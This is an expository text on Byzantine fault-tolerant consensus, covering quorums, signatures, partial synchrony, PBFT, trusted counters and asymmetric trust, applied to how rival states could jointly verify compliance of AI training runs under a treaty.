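*Authenticated Broadcast with a Partially Compromised Public-Key Infrastructure*, by Gordon, Katz and colleagues, calculates how stolen signing keys affect the number of verifiers needed. Suppose an honest verifier A sends "violation" to B and C, but B is dishonest and has copied A's private key. B can then show C the message "compliant" with A's signature, and C cannot tell whether B forged it or A signed both messages. The same ambiguity makes three verifiers too few when there are no signatures.

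If up to *a* liars hold the keys of up to *c* honest participants, with *c* at least 1, broadcast is possible only if *n* is greater than 2*a* + min(*a*, *c*), where min(*a*, *c*) is the smaller of *a* and *c*. One liar with one copied key raises the minimum from three to four. For two liars, one copied key raises it from four to six, and two copied keys raise it to seven. These figures are for a protocol that still protects the victims of key theft. Designers could instead count each victim as one of the *f* faulty verifiers, but the others might then record a finding that the victim never sent.

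Everybody must also hold the same list of public keys, as Katz stresses. If A gives B one public key and C another, A can sign a finding that B accepts as genuine and C rejects as a forgery. Borcherding, in *Levels of Authentication in Distributed Agreement*, observes that signed protocols have required complete agreement on the keys beforehand, which has to come from outside the system, for example from a trusted server that never fails. States could agree on the keys by printing them in the treaty that they all sign in one room, but they would have to agree again to replace a stolen key.

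Old signatures can also be reused. If A's verifier signs only the word "compliant" in March, anyone can present that signature again in June. Lamport and colleagues therefore add a sequence number to each message. A verifier's signed message would have to name the training run and the inspection round.

Signed verdicts may also have to serve as evidence for years. Dufay and Wattenhofer note that most common signature schemes would not withstand quantum computers, although researchers have studied replacements thoroughly. They are more cautious about threshold signatures, which can compress many signatures into one but require related keys. Either a trusted dealer must hand out these keys or a complicated protocol must generate them. Five states with at most two liars don't need threshold signatures, because a list of three ordinary signatures is short enough.

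The table gives the minimum number of participants when messages arrive on time. For broadcast with signatures, it uses f+2 as the minimum, since that is the smallest group certain to include two honest participants.

| Task | Without signatures | f = 1 | f = 2 | With signatures | f = 1 | f = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcast of one finding | 3f+1 | 4 | 7 | f+2 | 3 | 4 |
| Common list of all votes | 3f+1 | 4 | 7 | f+2 | 3 | 4 |
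| Consensus on a verdict | 3f+1 | 4 | 7 | 2f+1 | 3 | 5 |
| Broadcast when liars have copied the keys of f honest participants | 3f+1 | 4 | 7 | 3f+1 | 4 | 7 |

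## What happens when messages may be late?

The procedures for signed and unsigned messages both need a known limit on message delays. Once the limit has passed, a verifier that has heard nothing from A can record the default and continue. Without a limit, it cannot tell whether A's verifier has stopped working or its message is still on the way.

A system with no limit on message delays is asynchronous. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1985) that no deterministic protocol can guarantee a verdict in such a system if even one participant may stop. The result holds even when no participant lies and every message eventually arrives intact, so signatures would not help.

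### How a protocol can run for ever

The proof concerns undecided positions, in which either verdict is still possible, depending on the order in which messages arrive.

1. At least one starting position is undecided. Start with all verifiers at "compliant" and switch them to "violation" one at a time. If every starting position fixed the outcome, the outcome would have to flip at some switch, say C's. But the protocol must also work if C is silent from the beginning. The others then see the same thing before and after C's switch, so they reach the same verdict, which is a contradiction.

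2. From an undecided position, the network can always deliver the message that has waited longest, perhaps after some others, and leave the position undecided. Otherwise there would be a moment when the outcome depended on the order in which one verifier, say C, received two messages. Only C knows that order. C may have stopped, so the others must be able to decide without it. Whatever they decide, C may turn out to have been merely slow, and to have received the messages in the order that leads to the opposite verdict.

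3. Repeating step 2 produces an endless run. Every message arrives, no verifier ever stops, and nobody reaches a verdict.

The possibility that one verifier has stopped is therefore enough to prevent a guarantee of consensus. Fischer and colleagues show that consensus is possible without a limit on delays if all failures happen before the protocol starts and a majority of verifiers are working.

The theorem shows only that a protocol might run for ever, not that it will, and Fischer and colleagues suggest two ways around it. One is to accept termination with probability 1 instead of certainty. In a typical randomised protocol, the verifiers vote in rounds. Those that see a large enough majority adopt its vote, and the rest adopt the result of a coin flip that nobody could predict when the votes went out. An unlucky order of messages can keep the group split only as long as the coin also falls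 the wrong way. If each round has an even chance of producing agreement, the chance that ten rounds all fail is less than one in a thousand.

The coin affects only how long a decision takes. *From Few to Many Faults* (2025) describes a protocol of this kind that guarantees agreement and validity unconditionally. A protocol in *Optimal Adaptive Multi-Valued Byzantine Agreement* (2026) takes a constant number of rounds on average, however large the group, and tolerates any number of liars below a third of the group.

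The other way is to assume a little more about timing. In *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony*, Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer assume that message delays stay within a limit after some unknown time. Before then, messages may arrive late or not at all. The protocol must never produce conflicting verdicts, even before then, but it doesn't have to finish until delays are within the limit. Once they are, the procedure for signed messages needs at most 4(n+1) more rounds for n verifiers, or 20 for four. Delays have to stay within the limit only until the verifiers reach a decision.

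### Why signatures no longer help

Three verifiers that sign their messages can reach a verdict despite one liar if messages arrive on time, but not under partial synchrony. Dwork and colleagues prove the impossibility by comparing three situations.

| Situation | A's verifier | B's verifier | C's verifier | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | honest, "compliant" | honest, "compliant" | stopped | B decides "compliant" |
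| 2 | honest, "violation" | stopped | honest, "violation" | C decides "violation" |
| 3 | lies | honest, "compliant" | honest, "violation" | B decides "compliant", C decides "violation" |

In situation 1, B must eventually decide without C, and validity requires B to decide "compliant". Suppose this takes ten days. In situation 2, C decides "violation", also within ten days.

In situation 3, messages between B and C take eleven days. A behaves towards B exactly as it did in situation 1, and towards C exactly as it did in situation 2. On the tenth day, B decides "compliant" because it has seen only what it saw in situation 1, and C decides "violation" because it has seen only what it saw in situation 2. A has used only its own key. When B and C compare their messages on the eleventh day, the signatures prove that A lied, but both verdicts are already final.

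B could not have avoided this by waiting longer. Any protocol must stop waiting at some point in case C has stopped, and the messages may arrive a day after that point. If delays had a known limit, B could wait until the limit had passed and be sure that it had received everything C had sent.

The same argument works for three groups of up to *f* verifiers each, with one group lying and the other two cut off from each other. The minimum number of verifiers for consensus is therefore 3*f*+1 again, with or without signatures. If faulty verifiers can only stop, not lie, 2*f*+1 are enough.

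### Quorums of three and five

A protocol with *n* participants that tolerates *f* faulty ones cannot wait for more than *n*−*f* answers, because the rest may never arrive. It must therefore be able to decide based on matching votes from a large enough subset of the participants, called a quorum. A quorum's signed votes form a certificate that anyone can check.

Conflicting certificates must be impossible. An honest verifier never signs two conflicting verdicts, so it is enough for any two quorums to share at least one honest member. Two quorums of size *q* have 2*q* members, counting shared members twice. There are only *n* verifiers, so the quorums share at least 2*q*−*n* members.

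- With four verifiers and one liar, *q* is 3. Two quorums share at least 3+3−4 = 2 members, at most one of whom lies.
- With seven verifiers and two liars, *q* is 5. Two quorums share at least 5+5−7 = 3 members, at most two of whom lie.
- With three verifiers and one liar, *q* can be no more than 2. Two quorums may then share only one member, who may be the liar. A was that member in situation 3.

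In general, 2*q*−*n* must be at least *f*+1, while *q* can be at most *n*−*f*. Substituting *n*−*f* for *q* gives *n* ≥ 3*f*+1. *Symmetry all the way down* (Amores-Sesar, Cachin and colleagues, 2026) states the same two requirements for fail-prone sets, so a treaty could define quorums by blocs of states instead of by a count.

### A verdict by PBFT

*Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) presents a protocol, now known as PBFT, that uses such quorums. A file server that ran on several machines using PBFT was only 3% slower than an ordinary one.

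PBFT requires honest machines to compute identical results from identical inputs, but verifiers that interpret evidence may not. Castro and Liskov describe an extra step for such cases, in which a leader collects signed values from 2*f*+1 participants and proposes the whole set, and every participant applies the same rule to it, such as taking the median.

In the running example, B, C and D estimated 1.2, 1.1 and 0.9, against a cap of 1.0. Suppose A's verifier lies and signs a count of 0.5. A package contains three counts, at most one of them false, so the median always lies within the range of the honest counts. If all honest verifiers find more than 1.0, the verdict must be "violation". But when the honest counts fall on both sides of the cap, as they do here, the leader can choose the verdict by choosing which counts to package. The counts from B, C and D have a median of 1.1, which is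 a violation, while those from A, C and D have a median of 0.9, which is within the cap.

The three phases that follow take 24 messages among four verifiers if nothing goes wrong.

1. Pre-prepare: the leader signs the package with a case number and sends it to the other three.
2. Prepare: each of those three checks the signatures and makes sure that it has not already accepted a different package for this case from this leader. It then sends everybody a signed "prepare" message. A verifier treats the package as prepared once it holds the leader's proposal and matching "prepare" messages from two non-leaders, one of which may be its own.
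3. Commit: a verifier that has prepared the package sends everybody a signed "commit" message. When it holds three matching ones, including its own, it records the verdict as final.

A state without a verifier can ask all four for the result and accept any verdict that two of them report, since at least one of the two is honest.

Suppose A's verifier leads and tries to split the group. It sends the "violation" package to B and C and the "compliant" package to D. B and C exchange "prepare" messages, so both have prepared "violation". D has only A's proposal and its own "prepare" message, so it cannot prepare "compliant". A then sends a "commit" message for "violation" to B alone. B now holds three "commit" messages, from A, B and C, and records "violation". C holds only two and D has not prepared anything, so neither can decide.

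C and D started timers when the case opened. When these run out, C and D stop accepting A's proposals and ask for a new leader. Their signed requests include proof of any package they have prepared. B joins them once it has received both requests, because at least one of any two requests comes from an honest verifier. A single dishonest verifier therefore cannot remove a leader by itself.

The next leader, B, must collect three requests, counting its own, and show them to the others. Any three of the four verifiers include B or C, both of which hold proof that "violation" was prepared. B must therefore propose that package again, and the others check that it does. C and D can then complete the phases and record the same verdict as B.

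This example also shows why the commit phase is needed. If verifiers decided as soon as they had prepared a package, B might decide while no other honest verifier had prepared it. If B's line then failed, a new leader could collect requests from A, C and D that did not mention B's verdict, and propose the other verdict. Three "commit" messages guarantee that at least two honest verifiers hold the proof.

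Leadership rotates, so liars can hold it for at most *f* turns in a row. Timers double after each failed attempt, so they eventually exceed the real message delays unless the delays keep growing faster.

### Silence as a veto

Computer scientists divide a protocol's requirements into safety (nothing bad ever happens) and liveness (something good eventually happens). *Distributed Security* (2026) traces the distinction to a 1977 paper by Lamport. For verifiers, agreement and validity are safety requirements, and termination is a liveness requirement. With at most one faulty verifier among four, PBFT preserves safety however late the messages are, but its liveness depends on timing.

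If two of the four fall silent, the other two cannot form a quorum of three. A needs only one ally to block every verdict, including the one on its own training run. Neither has to sign anything false, and each can blame a broken connection. Negotiators might agree to count a missing verdict as a "violation", but verifiers could apply that rule only after a deadline, and under partial synchrony they have no deadline they can trust.

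*Attested Append-Only Memory* (Chun, Maniatis and colleagues, 2007) describes a group of four machines in which two are faulty and the two honest ones temporarily cannot reach each other. The faulty machines form a quorum with one honest machine for one decision, then with the other for a different decision.

A larger quorum protects better against conflicting verdicts but makes it easier to block a decision. With *n* verifiers and a quorum of *q*, up to 2*q*−*n*−1 liars cannot produce two conflicting certificates, and up to *n*−*q* silent verifiers cannot block a decision.

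| Verifiers | Quorum | Liars that cannot cause conflicting verdicts | Silent verifiers that cannot block a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 7 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| 7 | 6 | 4 | 1 |

*Pirateship* (Mishra, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) gives the trade-off as *n* ≥ 2(*c* + *f*_live) + *f*_safe + 1, where *f*_safe is the number of Byzantine participants that must not be able to break safety, *f*_live is the number that must not be able to block progress, and *c* is the number that may merely crash. Tolerating one more silent participant therefore requires two extra participants, while tolerating one more liar requires only one. He and Yu report matching figures for a protocol called Basilic, in which tolerating a participant that may do either requires three.

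Adding a fifth verifier to a group of four can make the group safer, even though it still tolerates only one arbitrary fault. *Real Life Is Uncertain. Consensus Should Be Too!* (Frank, Ponnapalli and colleagues, 2025) calculates the effect if each machine has a 1% chance of failing. Going from four machines to five reduces the chance that safety fails from about 0.06% to 0.001%, but raises the chance that progress stops from 0.06% to 0.10%.

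Frank and colleagues suggest assigning a higher fault probability to members from an enemy state. Rival governments would find it hard to agree on each other's probabilities. The calculation also assumes that members fail independently, but allied governments may well decide together to lie.

### Naming those who stall

Conflicting verdicts at least leave evidence. With four verifiers, any two quorums of three share at least two members, and a member's signatures on both verdicts prove that it broke the rules. *Accountable Liveness* (2025) notes that any partially synchronous protocol can be extended so that a conflict exposes a substantial share of the culprits, however many there are.

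A verifier that stays silent leaves no such signature. The same paper proves that a protocol designed to tolerate faults in up to a third of participants, as is usual, can identify those who stall it only if fewer than half are faulty and messages are late less than half the time. In its method, verifiers sign complaints against those that seem to be holding up a round. When messages arrive on time, honest verifiers never blame one another, so a majority cannot blame an honest verifier. If messages arrive on time in most rounds, any verifier that a majority blames in most rounds must be faulty.

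If two of four verifiers stall, an outsider cannot use a majority vote to tell which two did. Verifiers A and D can claim that B and C never answered, B and C can claim the reverse, and neither pair is a majority. With five verifiers, the three honest ones can outvote two that stall.

A group can also plan to recover from a conflict. In *Beyond Optimal Fault Tolerance*, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden (2025) use two limits on message delay, a short one for normal operation and a far longer one for emergencies. Their protocol does not rely on the long limit in normal operation. If conflicting decisions appear, the participants use the long limit to agree on which members the signatures incriminate, then remove those members and restart. As long as messages arrive within the long limit during the emergency, liars making up less than 5/9 of the group can cause at most one conflict, and those making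 up less than 2/3 can cause at most two. In a group of seven verifiers, three liars can therefore cause at most one conflict, and four can cause at most two.

The drawback is that recovery may cancel any decision made within the last two long limits, even a final one. If states set the long limit at a week, they should not impose an irreversible penalty until a verdict is more than two weeks old. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden prefer an automatic procedure because, during an attack, there may be no outside administrator whom everybody accepts. Rival states would have the same difficulty finding one.

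### Devices that prevent equivocation

The fourth verifier is needed because a lying verifier can sign contradictory statements. Chun and colleagues propose to prevent this with a small trusted device in each machine. The device keeps a log that the machine's owner can extend but not rewrite, and signs each entry together with its position. If A's verifier enters "compliant" at position 12, it can't show C a "violation" at position 12. The verifier could enter "violation" at position 13, but C would notice the gap and ask for position 12.

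Two quorums then need to share only one member, even if that member is a liar, because no member can support both verdicts. The condition becomes 2*q*−*n* ≥ 1. With *q* = *n*−*f*, this gives *n* ≥ 2*f*+1, so three verifiers with quorums of two can tolerate one liar even when messages are late. A group that keeps four verifiers and quorums of three can instead use the logs to preserve safety against two liars, although those two can still block a decision.

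Veronese, Correia and colleagues, in *Efficient Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, also reach 2*f*+1, with a simpler device than a whole log. Their protocol, MinBFT, uses a counter that attaches the next number to each message, signs the two together and never reuses a number. They write that the device is simple enough that a formally verified version is straightforward and commercial hardware may suffice.

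*Making Speculative BFT Resilient* (2019) shows that trusted devices cannot raise the number of tolerable faults unless more than two-thirds of the participants have one. In a group of three, a single refusal therefore removes the benefit. Even with these devices, a verifier can still report a false count at position 12 or send nothing.

Everyone must also trust whoever built the devices. Chun and colleagues explain that a bank protecting its own machines from hackers can set up the devices itself, but if a system's owners may be malicious, the participants have to trust a third party, such as the manufacturer. If A's government builds the device for A's verifier, it can include a way to sign twice. If one company builds all the devices, it could let any verifier equivocate.

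Even an honest manufacturer can make a flawed device. Mishra and colleagues report that attackers have extracted secrets from all major types of trusted processor, and that a flaw usually affects every device of the same type. The discovery of one flaw could therefore let all three verifiers equivocate at once. The same objection applies to plans to use AI chips as the trusted devices.

*Pirateship* reduces this risk by giving each decision two stages. A decision is committed once a majority approves it, assuming the devices work. A slower Byzantine protocol then audits it using the same messages, and would expose any equivocation. For a treaty, a committed verdict might justify sending inspectors, while penalties would wait for the audit. But the audit needs the larger number of participants, so it would not help a group of three.

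### Which timing model suits states?

Diplomacy usually allows days for messages that computers deliver in seconds. A three-day limit is more than 250,000 times as long as a one-second delay, so ordinary congestion would hardly ever make a message miss it. If all messages arrive within the limit, three verifiers that sign their messages are enough to reach consensus even if one is faulty, and a verifier that falls silent cannot delay the others beyond the deadline.

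A deadline is riskier when somebody wants messages to be late. Dwork and colleagues warn that if designers set the limit too low, all participants could soon count as faulty, and the guarantees do not cover faulty participants. Castro and Liskov add that an attacker can delay honest machines until the others exclude them, which is generally easier than taking control of them. Suppose A's verifier lies and A's government cuts C's lines for four days. Under a three-day limit, two of the three members count as faulty, and B and C may record different verdicts although both did everything they could.

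A state is most likely to lose its connections during a war or a severe crisis, when a false finding of non-compliance could do the most harm. A protocol for partial synchrony would wait until C reconnected, but it needs a fourth verifier and lets two uncooperative states delay a decision forever.

Lengthening the deadline is a reasonable answer in some cases. *Accountable Liveness* considers running a synchronous protocol with a very long deadline, but notes that every decision would then be slow. Slow decisions are a serious problem for payments but much less of one for a finished training run, whose operation count won't change. They matter more if the verdict is meant to stop a run in progress. With a one-week deadline for each round, signed broadcast would take two weeks to handle one liar, because it needs two rounds.

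States can also make a long limit more credible than computer engineers can, because they have other ways to deliver messages. If the agreement lets an embassy or a courier hand over signed messages, cutting C's cables delays its verdict by a few days at most. For four or more verifiers, the best fit seems to be Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden's approach, in which ordinary verdicts don't depend on a deadline and only recovery relies on a limit of weeks. Three verifiers must instead rely on either a deadline or trusted devices, and should base any deadline on how long a courier needs in a crisis.

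## Does the rule count machines or governments?

States A, B and C each run three verifiers, nine in all. Nine can tolerate two corrupt verifiers even when messages are late, since seven would be enough. But if A's government cheats, it can corrupt all three of its verifiers at once, and tolerating three takes ten participants.

How A would exploit this depends on the quorum size. With nine verifiers, two of them liars, the designers can choose a quorum of six or seven.

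- If the quorum is six, A can produce conflicting verdicts. Suppose B's three verifiers find a violation, C's three find none, and messages between B and C are late. A's verifiers sign "violation" for B and "compliant" for C, so each verdict has six signatures.
- If the quorum is seven, A cannot do this, because any two quorums share at least five members and A controls only three. A can still block every verdict by keeping its verifiers silent, since B and C have only six between them.

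Buying more machines does not help. If three states have four verifiers each, one dishonest government can corrupt four of the twelve, and tolerating four takes thirteen. In general, k states with m verifiers each have n = km participants, and one dishonest state accounts for f = m of them. The requirement n > 3f becomes km > 3m, or k > 3. The number of machines cancels out, so at least four governments are needed. (The proof that 3f or fewer participants can never tolerate f liars also relied on one party being able to run several participants.) If verifiers sign their messages and the messages arrive on time, consensus requires only n > 2f, which becomes k > 2, so three governments are enough.

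Counting individual verifiers is also misleading when states run different numbers of them. If A runs four and B, C and D run one each, a dishonest A controls four of the seven, which is more than any consensus protocol for seven equal participants can tolerate. If each government had one vote instead, the four could reach a verdict despite one liar. So f must include everything that one controller can corrupt, and when controllers differ in size, a list of which verifiers can fail together works better than a single number.

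### Sets instead of a number

*Byzantine quorum systems* (Malkhi and Reiter, 1998) uses such a list. Each entry is a fail-prone set, a group of participants that the designers assume can fail together. The guarantees hold as long as all the actual liars belong to one set on the list. The participants in the paper are servers that store copies of the same data. Malkhi and Reiter suggest that servers may fail together if they are close to one another, belong to the same administrative domain or run identical hardware and software.

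In the example with nine verifiers, the list has three sets, each containing one state's three machines. A plain limit of f liars is equivalent to listing every possible set of f participants.

Hirt and Maurer (2000), in *Player Simulation and General Adversary Structures in Perfect Multiparty Computation*, used the same kind of list for a related problem, in which players who do not trust one another compute a joint result. Two conditions on the list decide what a group can do:

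- Q3: no three sets on the list together contain every participant.
- Q2: no two sets on the list together contain every participant.

If at most f participants can lie, three sets of possible liars contain at most 3f participants, so Q3 amounts to n > 3f. Likewise, Q2 amounts to n > 2f. *Multiparty computation unconditionally secure against Q^2 adversary structures* explains that Hirt and Maurer extended results that held for fewer than a third or fewer than half of the players to Q3 and Q2, respectively.

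A short argument by Mizrahi and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Multivalued Consensus*, shows why three sets matter. Every verifier sends its verdict to all the others. A verifier then outputs a verdict if it received that verdict from everybody except, perhaps, members of one fail-prone set. Otherwise it abstains. Suppose B outputs "violation" and C outputs "compliant". Each of the following groups then fits inside a fail-prone set:

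- everyone who did not send "violation" to B;
- everyone who did not send "compliant" to C;
- the liars.

If Q3 holds, at least one participant belongs to none of these groups. That participant is honest but sent "violation" to B and "compliant" to C, which no honest participant does. So B and C cannot output opposite verdicts.

Signed broadcast works against any list. For the other tasks that Mizrahi and Wattenhofer examine, if the plain version requires fewer than a third of participants to be faulty, the version with sets requires Q3, and if it requires fewer than half, the version with sets requires Q2. The results for plain limits therefore translate as follows.

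| Task | Condition on the fail-prone sets |
|---|---|
| Broadcast or consensus without signatures, messages on time | Q3 |
| Consensus with signatures, messages on time | Q2 |
| Consensus when messages may be late, with or without signatures | Q3 |
| Broadcast with signatures, messages on time | none |

Protocols often translate too, although sometimes they become less efficient. For a yes-or-no verdict without signatures, the best known error-free deterministic protocol sends a number of bits that grows with n³ instead of n². The difference would hardly matter for a dozen verifiers.

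Q3 also provides quorums. In the simplest construction, each quorum contains every participant outside one fail-prone set. Any two such quorums share at least one member outside any given fail-prone set. Otherwise, that set and the two left-out sets would together contain everyone, which Q3 rules out. Malkhi and Reiter also consider servers divided into clusters, at most one of which fails. They treat each cluster as one "super-element" and need more than three clusters. One server can represent its whole cluster, so if four states run three verifiers each, a certificate needs only three signatures, from three different states.

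A shared archive of evidence may need a stricter condition. Suppose each state's server holds a copy and a reader consults only a quorum of servers. If the records are signed, Q3 is enough, because a dishonest server can withhold a record or return an old one but cannot alter it. If they are unsigned, Malkhi and Reiter prove that no four fail-prone sets may together contain all the servers, so the archive needs at least five states to tolerate one dishonest state. With this minimum, readers must also know the fail-prone sets to judge the replies, but an attacker could learn from a published list which combinations of dishonest servers the archive cannot withstand. Keeping the list from readers raises the minimum number of servers from 4f+1 to 5f, or from nine to ten if two may be dishonest.

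### Alliances, blocs and suppliers

In the table, each state runs one verifier, and states appear in the same set if they might lie together.

| States | Fail-prone sets | Q3 | Q2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four separate states | {A}, {B}, {C}, {D} | holds | holds |
| Five states, one allied pair | {A, B}, {C}, {D}, {E} | holds | holds |
| Five states, two allied pairs | {A, B}, {C, D}, {E} | fails | holds |
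| Five states in two blocs | {A, B, C}, {D, E} | fails | fails |

With four separate states, any three sets leave one state out. This is the familiar group of four that tolerates one liar.

With one allied pair, A and B, two of the five verifiers may lie, and the plain rule would require seven. Five are enough because only that pair can lie together, so any three of the possible groups of liars contain at most four of the five states. If A and B share one vote, the group again behaves like four participants. The guarantee fails if the list of possible colluders is wrong and, say, C and D are working together.

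A second alliance in effect reduces the five states to three participants: {A, B}, {C, D} and {E}. Because these groups include every state, the five cannot guarantee a verdict if messages may be late. If the two pairs disagree and messages between them are delayed, E can lead them to opposite verdicts, as one liar can among three participants.

With signatures and a deadline that everybody can meet, the two pairs and E can still reach a verdict, because Q2 holds. Signed broadcasts first give all honest verifiers the same list of votes. The honest verifiers then adopt a verdict if everyone who did not vote for it fits inside one fail-prone set, and otherwise adopt a default. Two different verdicts cannot both pass this test. Everybody failed to vote for at least one of them, so two fail-prone sets would together contain everyone, which Q2 rules out. If all the honest verifiers voted "violation",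 that verdict passes, because only liars did not vote for it and the liars fit inside one fail-prone set.

For two pairs and a single state, this rule gives the same result as a simple majority whenever the honest verifiers are unanimous. The results differ when an alliance is large. If A, B and C are allied and D and E are independent, Q2 holds, but the alliance would win every majority vote by three to two. Under the rule for fail-prone sets, D and E outvote A, B and C. This is mathematically necessary, but three sovereign governments may find it hard to accept.

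If states form two blocs, Q2 fails no matter how many states join each bloc, and even a hundred states behave like two participants. Signed broadcast still works, but the states cannot reach consensus on a verdict under the usual validity condition.

A non-aligned state helps only if neither bloc can make it lie. Suppose A and B form one bloc, C and D the other, and E belongs to neither. If E is fully independent, Q2 holds, as in the third row of the table. If either bloc could pressure E, the fail-prone sets are {A, B, E} and {C, D, E}. Together these contain all five states, so Q2 fails, even though E would never obey both blocs at once.

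A supplier can also be a controller. Four separate states satisfy Q3, but if C and D buy their verifiers from one firm that could hide instructions in the software, the list must include the set {C, D}. Together with {A} and {B}, that set contains all four states, so Q3 fails even though no government has changed its policy or joined an alliance.

One remedy is to vary several characteristics at once. *Asymmetric Grid Quorum Systems for Heterogeneous Processes* (Senn and Cachin, 2025) arranges participants in a grid by attributes such as location and operating system. Each attribute has at least four values, and there is exactly one participant for every combination of values. For treaty verifiers, the attributes could be state and supplier. Four states would each run one verifier from each of four suppliers, sixteen in all.

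Suppose one dishonest state and one dishonest supplier act together. Each controls four verifiers, including one they share, so seven of the sixteen may give false reports. Three such combinations involve at most three states and three suppliers, so they never include the verifier that the fourth state bought from the fourth supplier. Q3 therefore holds when seven verifiers give false reports, whereas a limit based only on the number of verifiers allows five. The practical difficulty is that every state must run equipment from every supplier, including any supplier that belongs to a rival.

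All these calculations start from one list that everybody accepts. But A may regard B and C as allies while B and C deny it, and no protocol can determine who is right.

### When each state chooses whom to trust

States that disagree about whom to trust might each keep their own list of trusted parties. *Secure Protocols with Asymmetric Trust*, by Damgård, Desmedt and colleagues, introduced a model in which each party may have a different list. Cachin and Tackmann's *Asymmetric Distributed Trust* (2019) used this model to define asymmetric quorum systems, in which each participant has its own fail-prone sets and its own quorums.

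- Availability: for every set on a participant's list, the participant has a quorum with no members from that set. A can therefore decide without waiting for anyone it suspects.
- Consistency: any quorum of A's and any quorum of B's share a member outside every group that A and B both believe could fail together.

Such quorums exist exactly when the lists satisfy a condition called B3, which applies to every pair of participants A and B, including a participant paired with itself. It requires that any set from A's list, any set from B's list, and any group that fits inside some set on each list together never contain all the participants. If everybody has the same list, B3 is the same as Q3.

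In their proof, Cachin and Tackmann assume that B3 holds and define each of a participant's quorums as everyone outside one set on its list. For any quorum of A's, any quorum of B's, and any group that both A and B believe could fail together, B3 implies that some participant is outside the group and outside both sets that the quorums leave out. This participant belongs to both quorums, so consistency holds.

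Suppose B3 fails, so that a set from A's list, a set from B's list and a group they both suspect together contain everyone. Availability gives A a quorum with no members from A's set, and B a quorum with no members from B's set. Any member of both quorums must then be in the group both suspect. If that whole group lies, their quorums share no honest member, and A and B may reach opposite verdicts.

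Private lists allow a kind of mistake that a common list does not. Cachin and Tackmann call an honest participant naïve if it misjudged who would lie, and wise if its list includes the actual liars. Their example has five participants, two of which lie, and the setting could be a shared archive.

1. A believes that at most one of the other four will lie. C expects up to two liars, one from A and B and another from D and E. The liars are B and D, so A is naïve and C is wise.
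2. A adds a corrected operation count to the archive, with its signature. It waits until four of the five participants, including itself, confirm that they have stored the new count. A, B, D and E confirm, while the message to C is late.
3. C looks up the count. Its own copy is out of date, and B and D also return the old count, which carries A's genuine signature. For C these three copies make up a quorum, so C accepts the old count.

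C was right about the liars but still ended up with the wrong figure because A had misjudged them. The guarantees of protocols with private lists therefore usually apply only to wise participants, and sometimes only to some of those.

Two large blockchain networks, the XRP Ledger and Stellar, let participants choose whom to trust. Their cryptocurrencies were the third- and eighth-largest by market value in August 2025, according to Senn and Cachin. In the XRP Ledger, which the company Ripple helped develop, each validator (a machine that takes part in consensus) keeps a list of other validators and considers only their votes. In Stellar, each participant names "slices", groups whose agreement is enough to convince it. A quorum is any group that contains a slice for each of its members. If a participant named a slice consisting only of itself, it would be a quorum on its own and could decide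 without the rest of the network.

Experience with the XRP Ledger shows how little room there may be for disagreement. Cachin and Tackmann describe how estimates of the required overlap between any two validators' lists rose from 20% in early work to more than 40% in a later analysis, then to at least 90% in a third, which assumed that fewer than a fifth of the validators on each list are faulty. The third analysis also found a case in which the protocol could get stuck if two validators' lists overlapped by less than 99%. Cachin and Tackmann conclude that, in essence, only identical lists rule this out.

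Participants have to coordinate to make their lists compatible. Senn and Cachin call this a "Catch-22" because participants need compatible assumptions before they can work together to agree on any. In both networks, companies and user communities publish recommended lists, and Senn and Cachin observe that the result resembles a centralised system with one common list. Their grid is a less centralised solution. Each participant decides which attribute best predicts failure, such as a verifier's state or supplier, and chooses from a menu of lists designed to be compatible. Rival states would still have to agree on the menu.

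### How many neutrals do two rivals need?

Cachin and Tackmann wrote about computer networks, but their condition can be applied to two rival states. Suppose A and B each trust only their own verifiers. A's list consists of one set containing all of B's verifiers, and B's list consists of one set containing all of A's. Together these sets contain every verifier, so B3 fails no matter how many verifiers each state has. Each state would act on its own verifiers' signatures, and the two could reach opposite verdicts.

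Adding one neutral verifier, N, that both states trust fixes this. Because N is on nobody's list, no three sets can together contain every verifier, so B3 holds. Each state now needs signatures from its own verifiers and from N, and an honest N signs only one verdict. The simplest protocol would be arbitration, in which both states adopt N's verdict, but it fails if N lies to either side.

Suppose instead that there are several neutrals, up to t of which may lie, and that neither state knows which ones.

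1. A's sets each consist of all of B's verifiers and some group of t neutrals.
2. B's sets each consist of all of A's verifiers and some group of t neutrals.
3. A and B do not suspect any of the same state verifiers, so the largest groups that both believe could fail together consist of t neutrals.

Three such sets can contain all the state verifiers and up to 3t neutrals. At least one neutral must remain outside them, so there must be at least 3t+1 neutrals. Adding verifiers on either side enlarges the states' sets but doesn't change this minimum.

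Private lists don't reduce the number of neutrals needed here. If A and B adopted a common list on which either state may lie together with any t neutrals, Q3 would also require 3t+1 neutrals. With signatures and a reliable deadline, a common list only has to satisfy Q2, which lowers the requirement to 2t+1.

| Neutrals that may lie | Neutrals needed if messages may be late or are unsigned | Neutrals needed with signatures and a reliable deadline |
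|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 7 | 5 |

*Byzantine Stable Matching* (2025) contains a similar calculation for two groups with separate limits on the number of liars. Without signatures, it is enough that fewer than a third of one group may lie, even if the whole of the other group lies. Here the neutrals are the group that stays under the limit.

The result also holds for more than two rivals if each trusts only its own verifiers. With ten such states, A and B each suspect that the other nine could lie together. Those two sets of suspects include every state's verifiers, so the group still needs 3t+1 neutrals. The need for neutrals depends on how many governments each state believes could lie together, so four governments that accept that at most one of them will lie need none.

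Once there are 3t+1 neutrals, they can run the consensus protocol by themselves. Each state can accept any verdict that t+1 neutrals report, since at least one of those must be honest. The states' own verifiers would then supply evidence and check the neutrals' work, but they would no longer need to vote on the verdict.

Finding four neutrals for a treaty could be difficult, because they must also be independent of one another. If one government funds two of them and can make both lie, those two form a single set. Each of the other two is its own set, so three sets contain all four neutrals and the condition fails. The four are then no better than three, even if they are laboratories in four different countries.

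### What private lists cannot do

B3 ensures that private quorums overlap, but not that participants can use them to reach consensus. Amores-Sesar, Cachin and colleagues (2025) report in *Weaker Assumptions for Asymmetric Trust* that earlier protocols therefore assumed a "guild", a group of wise participants that includes a quorum for each of its members. They prove that whenever a guild exists, one can work out a common list that serves every participant at least as well as its private list did, which would make private lists pointless in such cases.

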